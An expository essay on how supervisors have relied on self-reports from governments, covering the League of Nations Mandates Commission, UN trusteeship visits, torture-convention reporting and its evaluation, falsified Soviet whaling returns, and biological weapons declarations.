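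The Swiss member had read the same reports as his colleagues, but said that visiting Palestine "had entirely changed his point of view". Even he thought the Commission could not propose an official visit without causing an uproar. The members told the Council that they doubted whether they could make an adequate recommendation from written documents alone, even with the representative there to explain them. The rapporteur answered that the Council wanted only the best judgement they could form from the information they had.

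The Council sometimes sent its own commissions to mandated territories, for example to settle the frontier between Iraq and Turkey and the rights of Jews and Muslims at the Wailing Wall. In most cases, the parties had brought their dispute to the Council. None of the commissions was a routine check on an annual report.

### South West Africa, 1922

In May 1922 the South African administration of South West Africa sent an armed force against the Bondelswarts, a Nama people in the south of the territory who had resisted, among other things, a heavy tax on their hunting dogs. The force's two aircraft bombed the Bondelswarts' camp. About a hundred Bondelswarts died, including women and children.

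The League learned of the killings well before South Africa's annual report arrived. Newspapers had reported them, and in September 1922 the Haitian delegate, Dantès Bellegarde, denounced them before the League's Assembly, which referred to the affair in its resolution on mandates. The report for 1922 reached Geneva nine months later, on 14 June 1923. Within South Africa, the Administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, presented the expedition as prompt action against an armed rebellion, while an inquiry by the government's own Native Affairs Commission took the people's grievances much more seriously.

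When the Mandates Commission judged the affair in 1923, it had to work from documents that South Africa supplied. The territory's Secretary, Major Herbst, came to Geneva as an expert, so the best-informed witness was a senior member of the administration under criticism. The Commission's separate report on the affair criticized the administration, and its chairman added a harsher statement. In its observations on the territory that year, the Commission said it had "up to now, been hindered in its work by the insufficiency of its information".

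Relatives of the dead did not testify in Geneva, but the members could still make some progress because the documents South Africa sent disagreed. If there had been only one official account, they would have had Hofmeyr's version or nothing. South Africa had a parliament, a press and a second official body with a different view of the matter, so its own papers contained material for criticising it.

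### Syria, 1924 to 1926

The Syrian case allows a closer comparison, because the Commission put its opinion of French rule in writing less than a year before that rule nearly collapsed. At two meetings in the autumn of 1924, it examined the French report for July 1923 to July 1924. France's representative was Robert de Caix, a former Secretary-General of the French High Commissariat, and the members thought themselves extremely fortunate to have someone who knew the country so thoroughly. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Fifth (Extraordinary) Session of the Commission* (1924) noted "with satisfaction the success" with which France had tried to govern in line with the mandate.

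The members had been careful. They objected that an ordinance of April 1924, which charged a double duty of 30% on goods from countries next to Germany unless the importer had special papers, broke the rule of equal treatment in trade. They asked for statistics on births, deaths and schooling. They also hoped that France would allow full freedom to hold meetings and let the last of the people it had kept out of the country return. These last two points now look like the important ones, since they concerned the people most likely to have told a different story. In the document they appear as polite requests in an otherwise satisfied assessment.

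In the summer of 1925 the Druze of southern Syria rose against the French, and the revolt soon spread. Their complaints included forced labour and the high-handed methods of the French officer who governed them. That October rebels entered Damascus and French forces bombarded the city. The next French report due for examination covered only the calmer period before the revolt. The League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission, 7th Session* (1925), a report to the Council, records the Commission's decision to postpone examining it. The Commission asked France for a full account of the disturbances.

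The Commission then held a special session in Rome early in 1926. The members had a detailed French memorandum and, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported, a petition from a Syrian and Palestinian committee demanding that France give up the mandate. That February the Commission also collected newspaper clippings in English, French, German, Spanish and other languages, which are in the file that UN Archives Geneva lists as *Syria* (1926). De Caix appeared for France again, and this time the members questioned him sharply.

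The Commission criticised the earlier administration, above all for its lack of continuity. There had been five French high commissioners between 1919 and 1925, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (1926). The turnover was public knowledge, so the Commission could have asked about it in 1924. Later in 1926 the members questioned the High Commissioner at the time, Henri de Jouvenel, and accused him, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported, of ignoring the Council's instructions by refusing to negotiate with the Druze.

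The members were satisfied after questioning the French witness in 1924, but severely critical after questioning him under the same procedure in 1926, because by then they had rival accounts and knew that something had gone badly wrong. They made good use of outside information in oral examination but learned little new from the examination itself. France kept the mandate despite the criticism. The League continued to back French rule, and the army had put down the revolt within about a year.

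### The quarrel of 1926

After Syria, the Commission asked for better information. It submitted the longer questionnaire and told the Council that it sometimes could not judge whether a petition was justified. It suggested that hearing the petitioners might be indispensable in such cases.

The powers that held mandates reacted angrily at the Council in September 1926. Sir Austen Chamberlain, the British Foreign Secretary, opposed both the "long, inquisitorial" questionnaire and the hearings, according to *Mandate Problems*, a New Zealand press report in Papers Past. Aristide Briand of France also opposed them. They then praised the Commission's work as important. Daniel van Rees, the Commission's Dutch vice-chairman, was not appeased and replied that such criticism could make the work impossible, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported.

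Britain's objection to the questionnaire had some merit. The questionnaire contained 230 questions, by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's count, and applied to every B and C mandate, including Nauru, which had 1,068 inhabitants by the Commission's figure. A clerk who has to answer 230 questions may well copy last year's answers. Britain also objected to hearings, which its memorandum called "dangerous and useless", and the other mandatory powers opposed them too. They argued that hearings would turn the Commission into a court, weaken the authority of the government on the spot and encourage people who wanted disorder more than reform. Their unanimity carries less weight because Chamberlain told the Commons that Britain had consulted the Dominion prime ministers before replying (Hansard 1926), and three of the Dominions held mandates themselves.

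Opposition members of the Commons complained in December that Britain's representative had not treated the Commission's wishes properly, according to Hansard (1926). The New Zealand Herald's *League and Mandates* (1926) reported that the Council that month asked the Commission to reconsider the questionnaire and postponed the question of petitioners until March. But in March the Council saw "no occasion to modify the procedure", according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1927), though its rapporteur left open an exceptional procedure if the usual means failed in a particular case. The supervised governments sat on the Council, which decided how closely to supervise them, and they used that position to their advantage.

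### Samoa and the Japanese islands

The decision soon mattered in Western Samoa. In its early observations, the Commission had welcomed the progress in education there and noted that New Zealand protected Samoan workers as it protected its own. By 1927 a large part of the population had joined the Mau, a movement that refused to cooperate with the New Zealand administration. One of its leaders, the merchant Olaf Nelson, travelled to Geneva in 1928 to support a petition with nearly 8,000 Samoan signatures. The Commission did not hear him, but it heard Sir George Richardson, who had just stepped down as Administrator, and sided largely with New Zealand.

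Three New Zealand civil servants then inspected the administration for their government and found serious faults in its finances and staffing that the Commission had not uncovered by questioning Richardson. On 28 December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia, killing the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi and several others. In Samoa, as in South West Africa, the mandatory power's own officials found much of what the League had missed.

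In 1923 the Commission praised Japan's report on its mandated Pacific islands for following the questionnaire strictly, though the texts of the laws had not arrived. The mandate forbade fortifications, but during the 1930s rumours spread that Japan was building naval bases in the islands. When the Commission asked, the Japanese representative denied it. The Commission was still examining the islands in 1938, after Japan had left the League, and that year it asked for information on subjects including "the manners and customs of the natives". Post-war research suggests that large-scale military construction began only around the end of the decade, so the early denials may well have been mostly true, but they reassured hardly anybody. Japan would have denied building bases whether or not it was building them, so the denial had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was almost no evidence either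 way. A visit would have been in the interest of an innocent Japan as well as its suspicious neighbours.

### Information or theatre

In a 1945 study, Anker judged that the Commission's sources were in general "an excellent basis" for supervision, though in exceptional cases the Commission could work only within limits. Anker was a League official who had worked in the Mandates Section since 1931, so the study is itself a kind of self-report, and its admission of limits deserves more weight than its praise.

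The main modern account is Susan Pedersen's *The Guardians*, a history of the Commission that draws on archives in several countries. Pedersen does not think that League oversight reliably improved colonial rule, or that it brought about decolonisation, but she does not call it a failure either. According to the programme notes to HistoryCast's *Genf 1920*, she sees the Commission as a kind of stage on which people could at least raise questions of national sovereignty before world opinion. On this reading, the procedure mattered because governments had to defend their rule in public, in terms that their critics could then use against them.

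Michael Callahan argues in *Mandates and Empire* (1999) that the system had more practical effect, restraining British and French policy in Africa. Antony Anghie argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that the questionnaires and reports built up knowledge that helped to manage colonial peoples, so even an accurate report might do them little good.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A government may change its conduct without making its reports more revealing, as the polluting firm did in Macho-Stadler's model, so the restraint Callahan describes is compatible with uninformative reports. Ralph Bunche, an American political scientist, made the nearest thing to an independent test of conditions. He went to West Africa in the early 1930s to compare French Togoland, a mandate, with neighbouring Dahomey, an ordinary French colony, and found only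 small differences. This is evidence against large practical effects of mandate status, at least in one pair of territories under the same colonial power.

The cases suggest that the procedure was better at making governments answer in public, as Pedersen emphasises, than at revealing real conditions. The Commission found discriminatory duties and missing tax receipts because the evidence was in the documents. It learned of the killings and revolts from newspapers, petitioners and delegates, and its questioning then obliged governments to explain events that were already public. That obligation had some value, and the committees that later supervised human rights treaties copied much of the procedure.

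### When the supervisor could visit

Bunche later helped to design the United Nations trusteeship system, which succeeded the mandates. *Mandatory Statehood in the Making*, the concluding chapter of Pedersen's book (2015), traces how the new system drew on the League's practice and departed from it. The UN Charter of 1945 kept the annual report and the questionnaire. Article 87 also allowed the new Trusteeship Council to accept petitions and to "provide for periodic visits" to the territories, at times agreed with the administering governments. Petitioners could now write directly to the UN, and some spoke before the Council in person.

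Samoa was the first territory to receive a visiting mission, in 1947, after its leaders had petitioned for self-government. The visitors spent several weeks there and took the demand seriously, and New Zealand passed a law that year giving Samoans a much larger share in government. In 1928, the bearer of a petition with thousands of signatures had not been given a hearing. In 1954 a mission to Tanganyika concluded that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to setting a timetable, but Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

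In both places the visitors learned mainly what people wanted, and an administration's own report is a poor source on that. The visits were fairly weak as inspections. The missions usually came every three years, stayed for some weeks and agreed their dates in advance, so an administration had time to prepare. The effect of the visits is also hard to separate from that of direct petitions and oral hearings, which began at the same time, or from the growing strength of anti-colonial governments at the UN.

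The clearest case of a visit exposing poor conditions comes from the islands that Japan once held. The United States took them over as a trust territory in 1947 and reported on them every year. In 1961 a visiting mission criticised almost every part of the American administration, including transport, schools, medical care, unsettled claims for war damage and compensation for land the military had taken. Congress more than doubled the limit on spending there the following year. Earlier missions to the islands had written much gentler reports.

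## Reports answered by outsiders: the human rights treaties

The committees that supervise the United Nations human rights treaties kept much of the League's procedure, but they also take information directly from outside groups. An organisation of torture victims, for example, can write to a committee without sending its complaint through the government it accuses.

Some of the governments that negotiated these treaties doubted that reports alone would achieve much. In the 1965 debates on the convention against racial discrimination, several countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and France, considered state reporting meaningless unless individuals could also petition, according to Creamer and Simmons in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). The final text made reporting compulsory but let each state choose whether to accept petitions. Creamer and Simmons also note that in the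 early 1980s, some of the states drafting the Convention against Torture wanted a strong committee because "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful", but others resisted.

### From the report to the committee's conclusions

The UN counts nine core human rights treaties, and all except the one on enforced disappearances require periodic reports. Independent experts sit on the committees that review these reports, but the governments they supervise nominate and elect them.

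A state that joins the Convention against Torture owes its first report within a year and another at least every four years. It has to describe its laws and policies and give figures on allegations, investigations and prosecutions. Argentina's report of 2002, for example, broke down disciplinary investigations by province and outcome. The treaty's committee then sends the government a list of issues, with written questions about gaps and doubtful points. In 2010 the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the main treaty on civil and political rights, introduced an optional procedure in which it sends its questions first and the government's answers count as the report. This makes it harder for a government to fill pages with general statements, but it also directs the report toward problems the committee already knows about.

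Government officials then answer questions at a public meeting, which the UN calls a "constructive dialogue". Afterwards the committee publishes "concluding observations", which acknowledge progress, list its concerns and recommend reforms, though it cannot compel a government to adopt them.

In its observations, the committee sometimes tells a government what it should have been counting. In 2006 it told the United States that torture covered severe mental suffering of any duration, whereas the American government had limited mental torture to "prolonged mental harm". A government that uses a narrower definition than the treaty can report fewer cases of torture without stating anything it believes to be false.

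### Late and missing reports

Many governments report late or never. At the end of 2017, 62 of the 162 parties to the Convention against Torture, or nearly two in five, were behind on their reports. Of these, 25 had not sent their first report, and Somalia's was 26 years overdue. The other 37 had at least one later report overdue.

The committee causes part of this delay. If all 162 parties had kept to the four-year schedule, its ten part-time experts would have received about 40 reports a year. To manage its workload, the committee sometimes gives a state a later due date, and Creamer and Simmons still count those reports as overdue. The committees cope partly because so many governments fail to report on time. If every government caught up at once, the backlog of unread reports would grow.

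The political scientists Creamer and Simmons found no correlation between whether a state reported and how well it had protected rights beforehand. This does not support the unravelling argument, under which a reader should assume the worst of a government that sends nothing. In an earlier article, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), they found that governments were more likely to report if their neighbours did, if they were more committed to human rights and if they had the institutions to produce a report. New democracies were much less likely to report than other states, perhaps because an active public would read what they wrote, but the reports they did send were exceptionally good.

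A missing report therefore shows that a government has failed in its duty to report, and often that it lacks staff or fears the political consequences. By itself, it is weak evidence of whether the government tortures people. The committee has begun to review some states that never sent a first report, using information from other sources.

### Why an admission can be a good sign

The authors also coded the reports for quality and responsiveness to the committee's earlier concerns. Democracies generally identified shortcomings in their own compliance and answered the committee's questions. Autocracies did so much less often, although they were no less likely to send a report. Among states that kept reporting, quality tended to improve over time.

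This pattern complicates the rule that an adverse report is bad news. Imagine 100 governments, 50 open and 50 closed. Torture is common in 10 of the open states and 30 of the closed ones. Open governments often admit serious problems, even where torture is rare, while closed ones hardly ever do.

| | Reports admitting a serious problem | Reports admitting none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 open governments | 28, of which 8 come from states where torture is common | 22, of which 2 |
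| 50 closed governments | 4, of which 3 | 46, of which 27 |
| All 100 | 32, of which 11 (34%) | 68, of which 29 (43%) |

Across all 100 invented governments, torture is less likely to be common in those that admit a problem. But among the open governments, an admission raises the chance that torture is common from 20% to 29%, and among the closed ones, from 60% to 75%. A committee that ranked countries by what they admitted would put many of the wrong ones at the top. It has to compare each report with those of similar governments, or with the same government's earlier reports.

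### Rival accounts

The Committee against Torture began to post shadow reports systematically in 2007. Creamer and Simmons counted these alternative reports for 49 rounds of reporting between 2007 and 2014, and found that the committee typically received more than five for each government report. In all but two of those years, more came from organisations based in the reporting country than from international groups such as Amnesty International. The count understates local involvement, because broad coalitions wrote most of the domestic reports.

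These accounts often describe how a law's application differs from its text. When the committee reviewed Ecuador in 2010, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in places of detention that did not fit the government's account, and the committee addressed the discrepancy in its conclusions. In Mexico, local organisations reported ill-treatment of people with disabilities in institutions, where the protections the government described were not working.

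A supervisor can also learn from the number of shadow reports. Groups made hardly any effort where torture was minimal, and sent two or three local reports where it was more regular. The amount of shadow reporting had practically no relationship with the quality of the official report, so the groups were responding to how governments behaved rather than to how well governments reported.

The committee learns least from local groups in the countries where it most needs their reports. Local groups were much more reluctant than international ones to write about governments that tortured systematically. If no local organisation writes in, the country may have little torture, or complaining about torture there may be dangerous. The committee can usually use other sources to tell which.

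### Better conduct and truer reports

A reporting duty can improve a government's conduct without making its reports more accurate, just as Macho-Stadler's polluting firm cut its emissions but still claimed full compliance. Conversely, a ministry that has to answer questions in Geneva might learn to write frank, well-organised reports while its police behave as they did before.

Nearly all the data that Creamer and Simmons collected concern conduct. They argue that the reporting process has consequences "independent of whether the report itself is evasive or inaccurate", because it gives the committee and outside groups a chance to contradict the government. Their coding of quality measures whether a government admitted shortcomings and answered questions. A government could do both and still understate the number of victims. Creamer and Simmons concede in their 2020 article that "there is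 no way to know whether the data" they coded "are accurate". Shadow reports cannot settle whether the data are accurate, because the groups that write them usually see only some of the prisons.

### Does reporting reduce torture?

For a long time most commentators thought reporting under the human rights treaties did little. Emilie Hafner-Burton wrote in *Making Human Rights a Reality* (2013) that "the reports often don't seem to lead to results that matter". Creamer and Simmons call this an informal consensus that nobody had tested, and their 2019 study tried to test it.

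They followed 154 parties to the Convention against Torture from 1988 to 2014, 53 of which had completed at least three full rounds of reporting and review. They measured conduct with scores developed by Christopher Fariss (2014), which cover torture and other abuses such as extrajudicial killing, disappearances and arbitrary detention. A score of 0 is the average over all countries and years, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better.

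Fariss designed the model behind the scores to correct for a bias in older measures. Human rights monitors have probably become stricter and better informed over the decades, so a country whose conduct stayed the same could appear to be getting worse.

The harder problem is that states with more reviews may differ in other ways from states with fewer, and ordinary regression handles this badly. Suppose a review leads a government to set up a national human rights institution, which then makes the next report more likely and also protects prisoners. Holding the institution constant removes part of the review's benefit from the result, while ignoring it attributes to the review what the institution did by itself.

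Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in each year, given its wealth, population, institutions, past conduct and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to states that were reviewed when a review was unlikely, or not reviewed when one was likely. In an invented example, 40 of 50 states with strong institutions undergo review, as do 10 of 50 with weak institutions. Strong institutions add 1 point to a state's score and a review adds 0.2. The reviewed states' average score is 0.8 higher than that of the unreviewed states, mostly because more of them have strong institutions. The weighting counts each reviewed state with strong institutions 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) and each reviewed state with weak ones 5 times (1 ÷ 0.2), and treats the unreviewed states in the same way. Both groups then contain strong and weak states in equal numbers, and the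 difference falls to 0.2, the true effect of a review.

The analysis of the real data used scores from two years after each review. The estimated effect of a single review was 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and in some versions of the model was not distinguishable from it. The effect of a longer history of reviews was clearer. A state that had been through one more review than a comparable state scored about 0.235 higher on average. For comparison, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 between 2004 and 2005, around the Orange Revolution. Argentina's rose by 0.267 in the same year, when President Néstor Kirchner was purging the military and police leadership.

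The authors describe the effect as modest and therefore more believable. But in their model, each additional review adds the same amount, so three would add about 0.7, which is more than Argentina's whole improvement of about 0.63 from 2004 to 2013. Three rounds of questions and recommendations seem unlikely to do that much by themselves, so the estimate probably includes some of the effect of other reforms.

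### Were these governments improving anyway?

A government that has decided to reform its police may also be more willing to send a delegation to Geneva. Creamer and Simmons tried to account for this by including several signs of such willingness in their weights, among them recent moves towards democracy, the share of human rights treaties the state had joined and whether it let individuals complain to the committee.

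They also point out that the states that reported started with worse average scores than those that never did, and later overtook them. This is good evidence against the idea that only governments with clean records report. It is weaker evidence against the idea that improving governments are the ones that report, because a state that turned to reform in the 1990s would have gained both reviews and a better score by 2014. Scores also rose among the states that never reported.

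Finally, the authors asked how large a hidden difference between reviewed and unreviewed states would have to be to undermine their result. The effect of an additional review stayed statistically significant at the usual 5% level until the hidden advantage of reviewed states reached 0.1, and at the looser 10% level until about 0.16. They conclude that unobserved factors are unlikely to disturb the finding much. But 0.1 is little more than half of what Ukraine gained in one year, and political will is important and very hard to measure. The result supports a real effect, but that effect could be much smaller than estimated.

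The scores could also be wrong in either direction. Fariss's correction adjusts for standards that change over time, but not for a sudden increase in scrutiny of one country. If a review produces shadow reports and newspaper stories, people who compile the underlying data may record more abuse in that country, and the study would then understate the review's benefit. But Darius Rejali argues in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that public monitoring has encouraged police to use methods that leave few marks. If reviews had that effect, a country's score could improve more than its treatment of prisoners.

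### How a report might change a government

In their 2020 article, which covers four treaties, Creamer and Simmons propose four ways in which reporting could lead to better conduct. (The journal later corrected three of the article's figures online, because of production errors, according to an erratum by Creamer and Simmons.)

One mechanism is elite socialisation, in which officials who repeatedly meet respected experts and have to justify themselves come to accept the standards they are judged by. This is plausible, but acceptance is hard to distinguish from politeness, because an official who thanks the committee for its advice may not intend to follow it.

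Another is learning, because ministries writing a report have to gather information they may never have collected before, and the committee can pass on what has worked elsewhere. The authors surveyed 26 current and former committee members, of whom 70% agreed or strongly agreed that reporting had helped them learn about common failings and good practice. The survey shows that supervisors learn from reports, but it provides little evidence about whether governments do. Jasper Krommendijk, who interviewed officials in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland for a 2014 study, concluded that they were generally unwilling to learn much from the process. Wealthy democracies may have the least to learn, so his finding does not rule out larger effects elsewhere.

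Reports can also help develop the law, because courts use what the committees write about them. In a 2007 case about a Swiss journalist, the European Court of Human Rights referred to the Human Rights Committee's 2001 conclusions on Britain. So a review of one country can affect the law in another. Some lawyers object that courts should not rely on interpretations that the states before them never accepted.

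The best evidence concerns domestic mobilisation, in which citizens, journalists and opposition politicians use the review to put pressure on their own government. For the 2019 study, Creamer and Simmons searched leading newspapers in 15 Latin American countries and found that coverage rose sharply in the year of a review. Venezuelan papers had almost ignored the committee until 2014, when they published 25 articles on that year's review. Creamer and Simmons chose the region because it had fairly free newspapers, active civil society and a history of torture. Their findings may therefore not apply to stable autocracies, where they expect fear of repression to outweigh any benefit.

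Legislators used the recommendations too. In May 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet presented a bill that September and cited the recommendation, but the lower house never passed it. Ten deputies introduced another bill in 2014, again citing the committee. It became law in 2016, after senators had removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for torture. The authors think the committee gave politicians who already wanted such laws a respected source to quote. They do not claim that it caused the laws.

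Argentina took longer. In 2004 the committee recommended a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture, but the legislature did not create one for eight years. A visit by a UN subcommittee in 2012 finally moved the senators, one of whom urged his colleagues to hurry because the subcommittee would be coming back. In that year's debates, Senator Miguel Pichetto reminded the chamber that the committee had criticised Argentina for keeping no register of torture cases, and he asked for one. Without a register, even an honest official could not have told the committee how many cases there were.

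## False returns by governments: whaling and weapons declarations

Soviet whaling fleets kept detailed records of their whaling, and biologists have since compared these with the catches the Soviet government reported abroad.

Fifteen governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. It created the International Whaling Commission, which set catch limits and seasons and banned whalers from killing certain species, undersized animals and nursing females. Governments had to send a statistical bureau the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales their fleets caught. Each factory ship, which processed the whales that smaller boats killed, also carried an inspector, but the ship's own government appointed and paid him, and nobody else checked until 1972.

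### The missing whales

Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and left almost 180,000 of them, one in three, out of the returns. The table gives their figures for some species.

| Species and ocean | Reported | Killed | Reported per 100 killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern right whale, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 | 0.1 |
| Right whale, North Pacific | 11 | 681 | 2 |
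| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 | 6 |
| Sperm whale, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 | 64 |
| Killer whale, North Pacific | 401 | 401 | 100 |
| Fin whale, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 | 118 |
| Sei whale, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 | 148 |

The government reported more fin whales than its fleets caught, and in the North Pacific more sei whales too, because officials sometimes replaced illegal whales with legal ones on paper. In the Antarctic, it left out more than 26,000 sei whales. Counting each species and ocean separately, the government left out about 190,000 whales and reported about 13,000 that were never caught. The net total understates the falsification because the Invented catches offset some of the missing ones.

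A reader who knew only that a third of the whales were missing from the returns could not have corrected them. Multiplying every figure by 1.5 would put the Antarctic humpback catch at about 4,000 instead of nearly 49,000, and would make the fin whale figure less accurate. The size of the error depended on the rules for each species. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, found false figures for eight of the twelve species that the fleets hunted there. The Commission had placed few restrictions on the other four (killer, minke, Bryde's and Baird's beaked whales), so the government had little reason to falsify those catches.

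### Inspectors with a production bonus

The pressure to break the rules came from the planning system, according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011), which draws on interviews with former whalers and secret industry reports. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting the state's production target and 60% for exceeding it by a fifth. The ministry often set the next year's target at the level they had just reached.

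The inspectors worked for the same ministry and received the same bonuses as the whalers, but their reports to Moscow could be very frank. In 1967 the inspectors on the factory ship *Dalniy Vostok* wrote that the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had strictly followed the regulations. The fleet had killed 132 right whales that season, and the inspectors recorded a fine for one of them. The following year, an inspector with the *Vladivostok* fleet cabled the ministry that the captain was hunting protected bowhead whales. The ministry took two weeks to order him to stop.

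These inspectors measured and recorded violations fairly well. Officials introduced the falsehood later, when they decided what to send abroad. Better measurement would have improved the secret reports but not the international returns.

### Two sets of records

For each kill, the catcher boat's crew recorded the species, time and position on one side of a form called a whale passport. Scientists on the factory ship recorded the whale's sex, length and reproductive condition on the other side. These records were secret, so nobody on board had much reason to falsify them. At the end of the season, an officer called the Engineer of Whaling was mainly responsible for preparing the false version.

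A fleet that reported too few whales for its oil output would have attracted attention. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) describes how officials kept the catches consistent with reported oil production by overstating the lengths of small whales, recording small females as larger males, or reporting two or three small animals as one or two big ones. A supervisor who compared one part of the return with another, as the Mandates Commission did with tax receipts, would have missed some of the falsification.

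Some of the secret papers were false too. In its internal production report for 1967, the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet claimed 4,785 whales and listed no right, gray or blue whales. The scientists and inspectors counted 5,097, including 132 right, 124 gray and 43 blue whales. Ivashchenko and colleagues could not explain why anyone would falsify a document that foreigners would never see. They relied on the scientific and inspection reports, which people who had served in the fleets confirmed were true.

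The rules required the research institutes to destroy the passports, usually by burning them, once scientists had analyzed them. Dmitriy Tormosov, a biologist who also served as an inspector, thought this an unacceptable waste of data and secretly kept more than 57,000 of them. They cover 15 years of whaling by the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet. Other scientists' summaries survived in archives, including one in Vladivostok.

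In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists about the illegal whaling. This was 45 years after the first false returns. About 1,500 scientists attended, according to the editors of Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*.

### What the false figures did to stocks and quotas

Biologists use catches to estimate how many whales there were originally. Suppose a stock holds 10,000 whales and a fleet kills 5,000 but reports only 500. Other whalers now find half as many whales per day. A scientist who believes the return will conclude that removing 500 whales halved the stock, so it must have started at only 1,000. If a later survey finds 1,000 whales, the scientist will think the stock has fully recovered, although it is at a tenth of its original size.

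In the North Pacific, false reports of the sex of whales caught contributed to a harmful rule. Soviet fleets were killing mostly undersized female sperm whales but reporting large numbers of males. The Commission therefore believed that whalers were taking too many males, and it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which were already more depleted than the males.

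The Antarctic humpbacks collapsed after two Soviet fleets killed nearly 25,000 of them in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations on land in Australia and New Zealand had to close for lack of whales. The Commission also contributed to overhunting by repeatedly setting limits above what its own scientists recommended, largely at the insistence of other whaling nations, including the Netherlands. Accurate Soviet returns would have given the scientists a stronger case, but the Commission might still have voted for the higher limits.

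National shares of the catch also became meaningless. The Soviet Union had agreed to take 20% of the Antarctic catch in 1962–63, measured in units that counted one blue whale as two fin whales or six sei whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham put its actual share at almost 34%.

### Suspicion without proof

Other governments had clues that the Soviet returns were false. In the early 1960s the Commission asked three independent scientists to assess the Antarctic stocks. In other countries' data, the catch per unit of effort and the average length of the whales fell steadily. Sidney Holt, one of the three, described the Soviet figures as "all over the place". A Soviet fleet captain advised Holt not to waste too much time on them, and the scientists left most of the Soviet figures out of their calculations.

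Soviet whalers also returned two metal tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but claimed to have found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. The Soviet Union ran four Antarctic fleets to catch a quota that two could have filled, which outsiders could attribute to socialist economics. Two historians of whaling later calculated from the false catch figures that whale oil cost the Soviet fleets 2.4 times as much to produce as it would have cost to buy.

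Nobody made a formal accusation at the Commission. The Norwegians feared that the Soviet Union would leave the convention, and a government could report only its own violations. The critics also did not know how large the catch was. A reader can often tell that figures are unreliable long before anyone knows the true ones.

### After the observers came

Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but the Commission did not introduce them until 1972. The Soviet government delayed the scheme for years, for instance by demanding observers from communist countries and a new division of quotas first. It had good reason to stall, as a secret fleet report of the early 1960s shows. The report cited an estimate that 60% of the whales killed by Soviet Antarctic fleets were caught illegally, and predicted that the fleets would lose this part of their catch once observers arrived.

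Soviet returns did become more accurate. For 1973 and 1974, the lengths of North Pacific sperm whales in the Commission's database match the internal Soviet reports exactly. But the Commission lowered the minimum length in the same year it sent observers. Many small whales that the fleets once had to disguise were now legal, so some of the improvement may have come from the weaker rule.

Japanese returns raise the same difficulty. In 1968 and 1969, Japanese fleets in the North Pacific reported that 97% of the female sperm whales they killed were at least 11.6 metres long. The true Soviet figure was under 7%. Choosier hunting by Japanese crews is unlikely to explain the gap, because Soviet crews also looked for the largest whales and the gap persisted where both hunted in the same waters. There, in August 1969, Japan reported that 454 of 461 females were of legal size, compared with 8 of the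 250 killed by the Soviet *Slava* fleet. In 1973 and 1974 the Japanese proportion fell to about 12%. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute this drop to the observers, but after the rule changed, whalers also no longer gained anything by reporting a 10-metre female as 11.6 metres.

The Antarctic returns contain another sign of fabrication. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) found that 88.5% of the lengths Japan reported for females before 1972 fell between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, just above the legal minimum. They compared these with true records from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy*, the fleet whose passports Tormosov had saved.

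Observers did not end the illegal whaling. Soviet crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observers' first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Catcher crews radioed ahead so that the factory crew could distract the observer for the half hour needed to cut up a whale. Japan and the Soviet Union supplied the observers for each other's ships, and some Japanese observers knowingly went along with illegal catches while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. There is a stronger hint that outsiders matter in the *Slava*'s early record, since Norwegians worked aboard during its first two Antarctic seasons and the illegal catches began only in the third.

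### Biological weapons declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no routine inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations instead, called confidence-building measures. Each government should describe its high-security laboratories, its biological defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease and its policy on publishing research. A 1991 revision added questions about legislation, vaccine plants and any offensive or defensive programme since 1946.

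The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had 190 members after two more states joined in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In the early 2020s only about half of the members sent a declaration in a typical year, and earlier participation was lower. The public can read a declaration only if the government that sent it consents, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports that few people analyse the declarations and that there are doubts about their accuracy and completeness.

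The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange of declarations in 1987. Its declarations described research centres and defensive work but did not disclose an offensive programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The early forms asked about laboratories and outbreaks, not about weapons, so a government could leave out a great deal by answering narrowly.

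In April 1979 an accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The KGB removed hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. In 1993 they published findings that pointed to inhaled anthrax, which contaminated meat would not explain.

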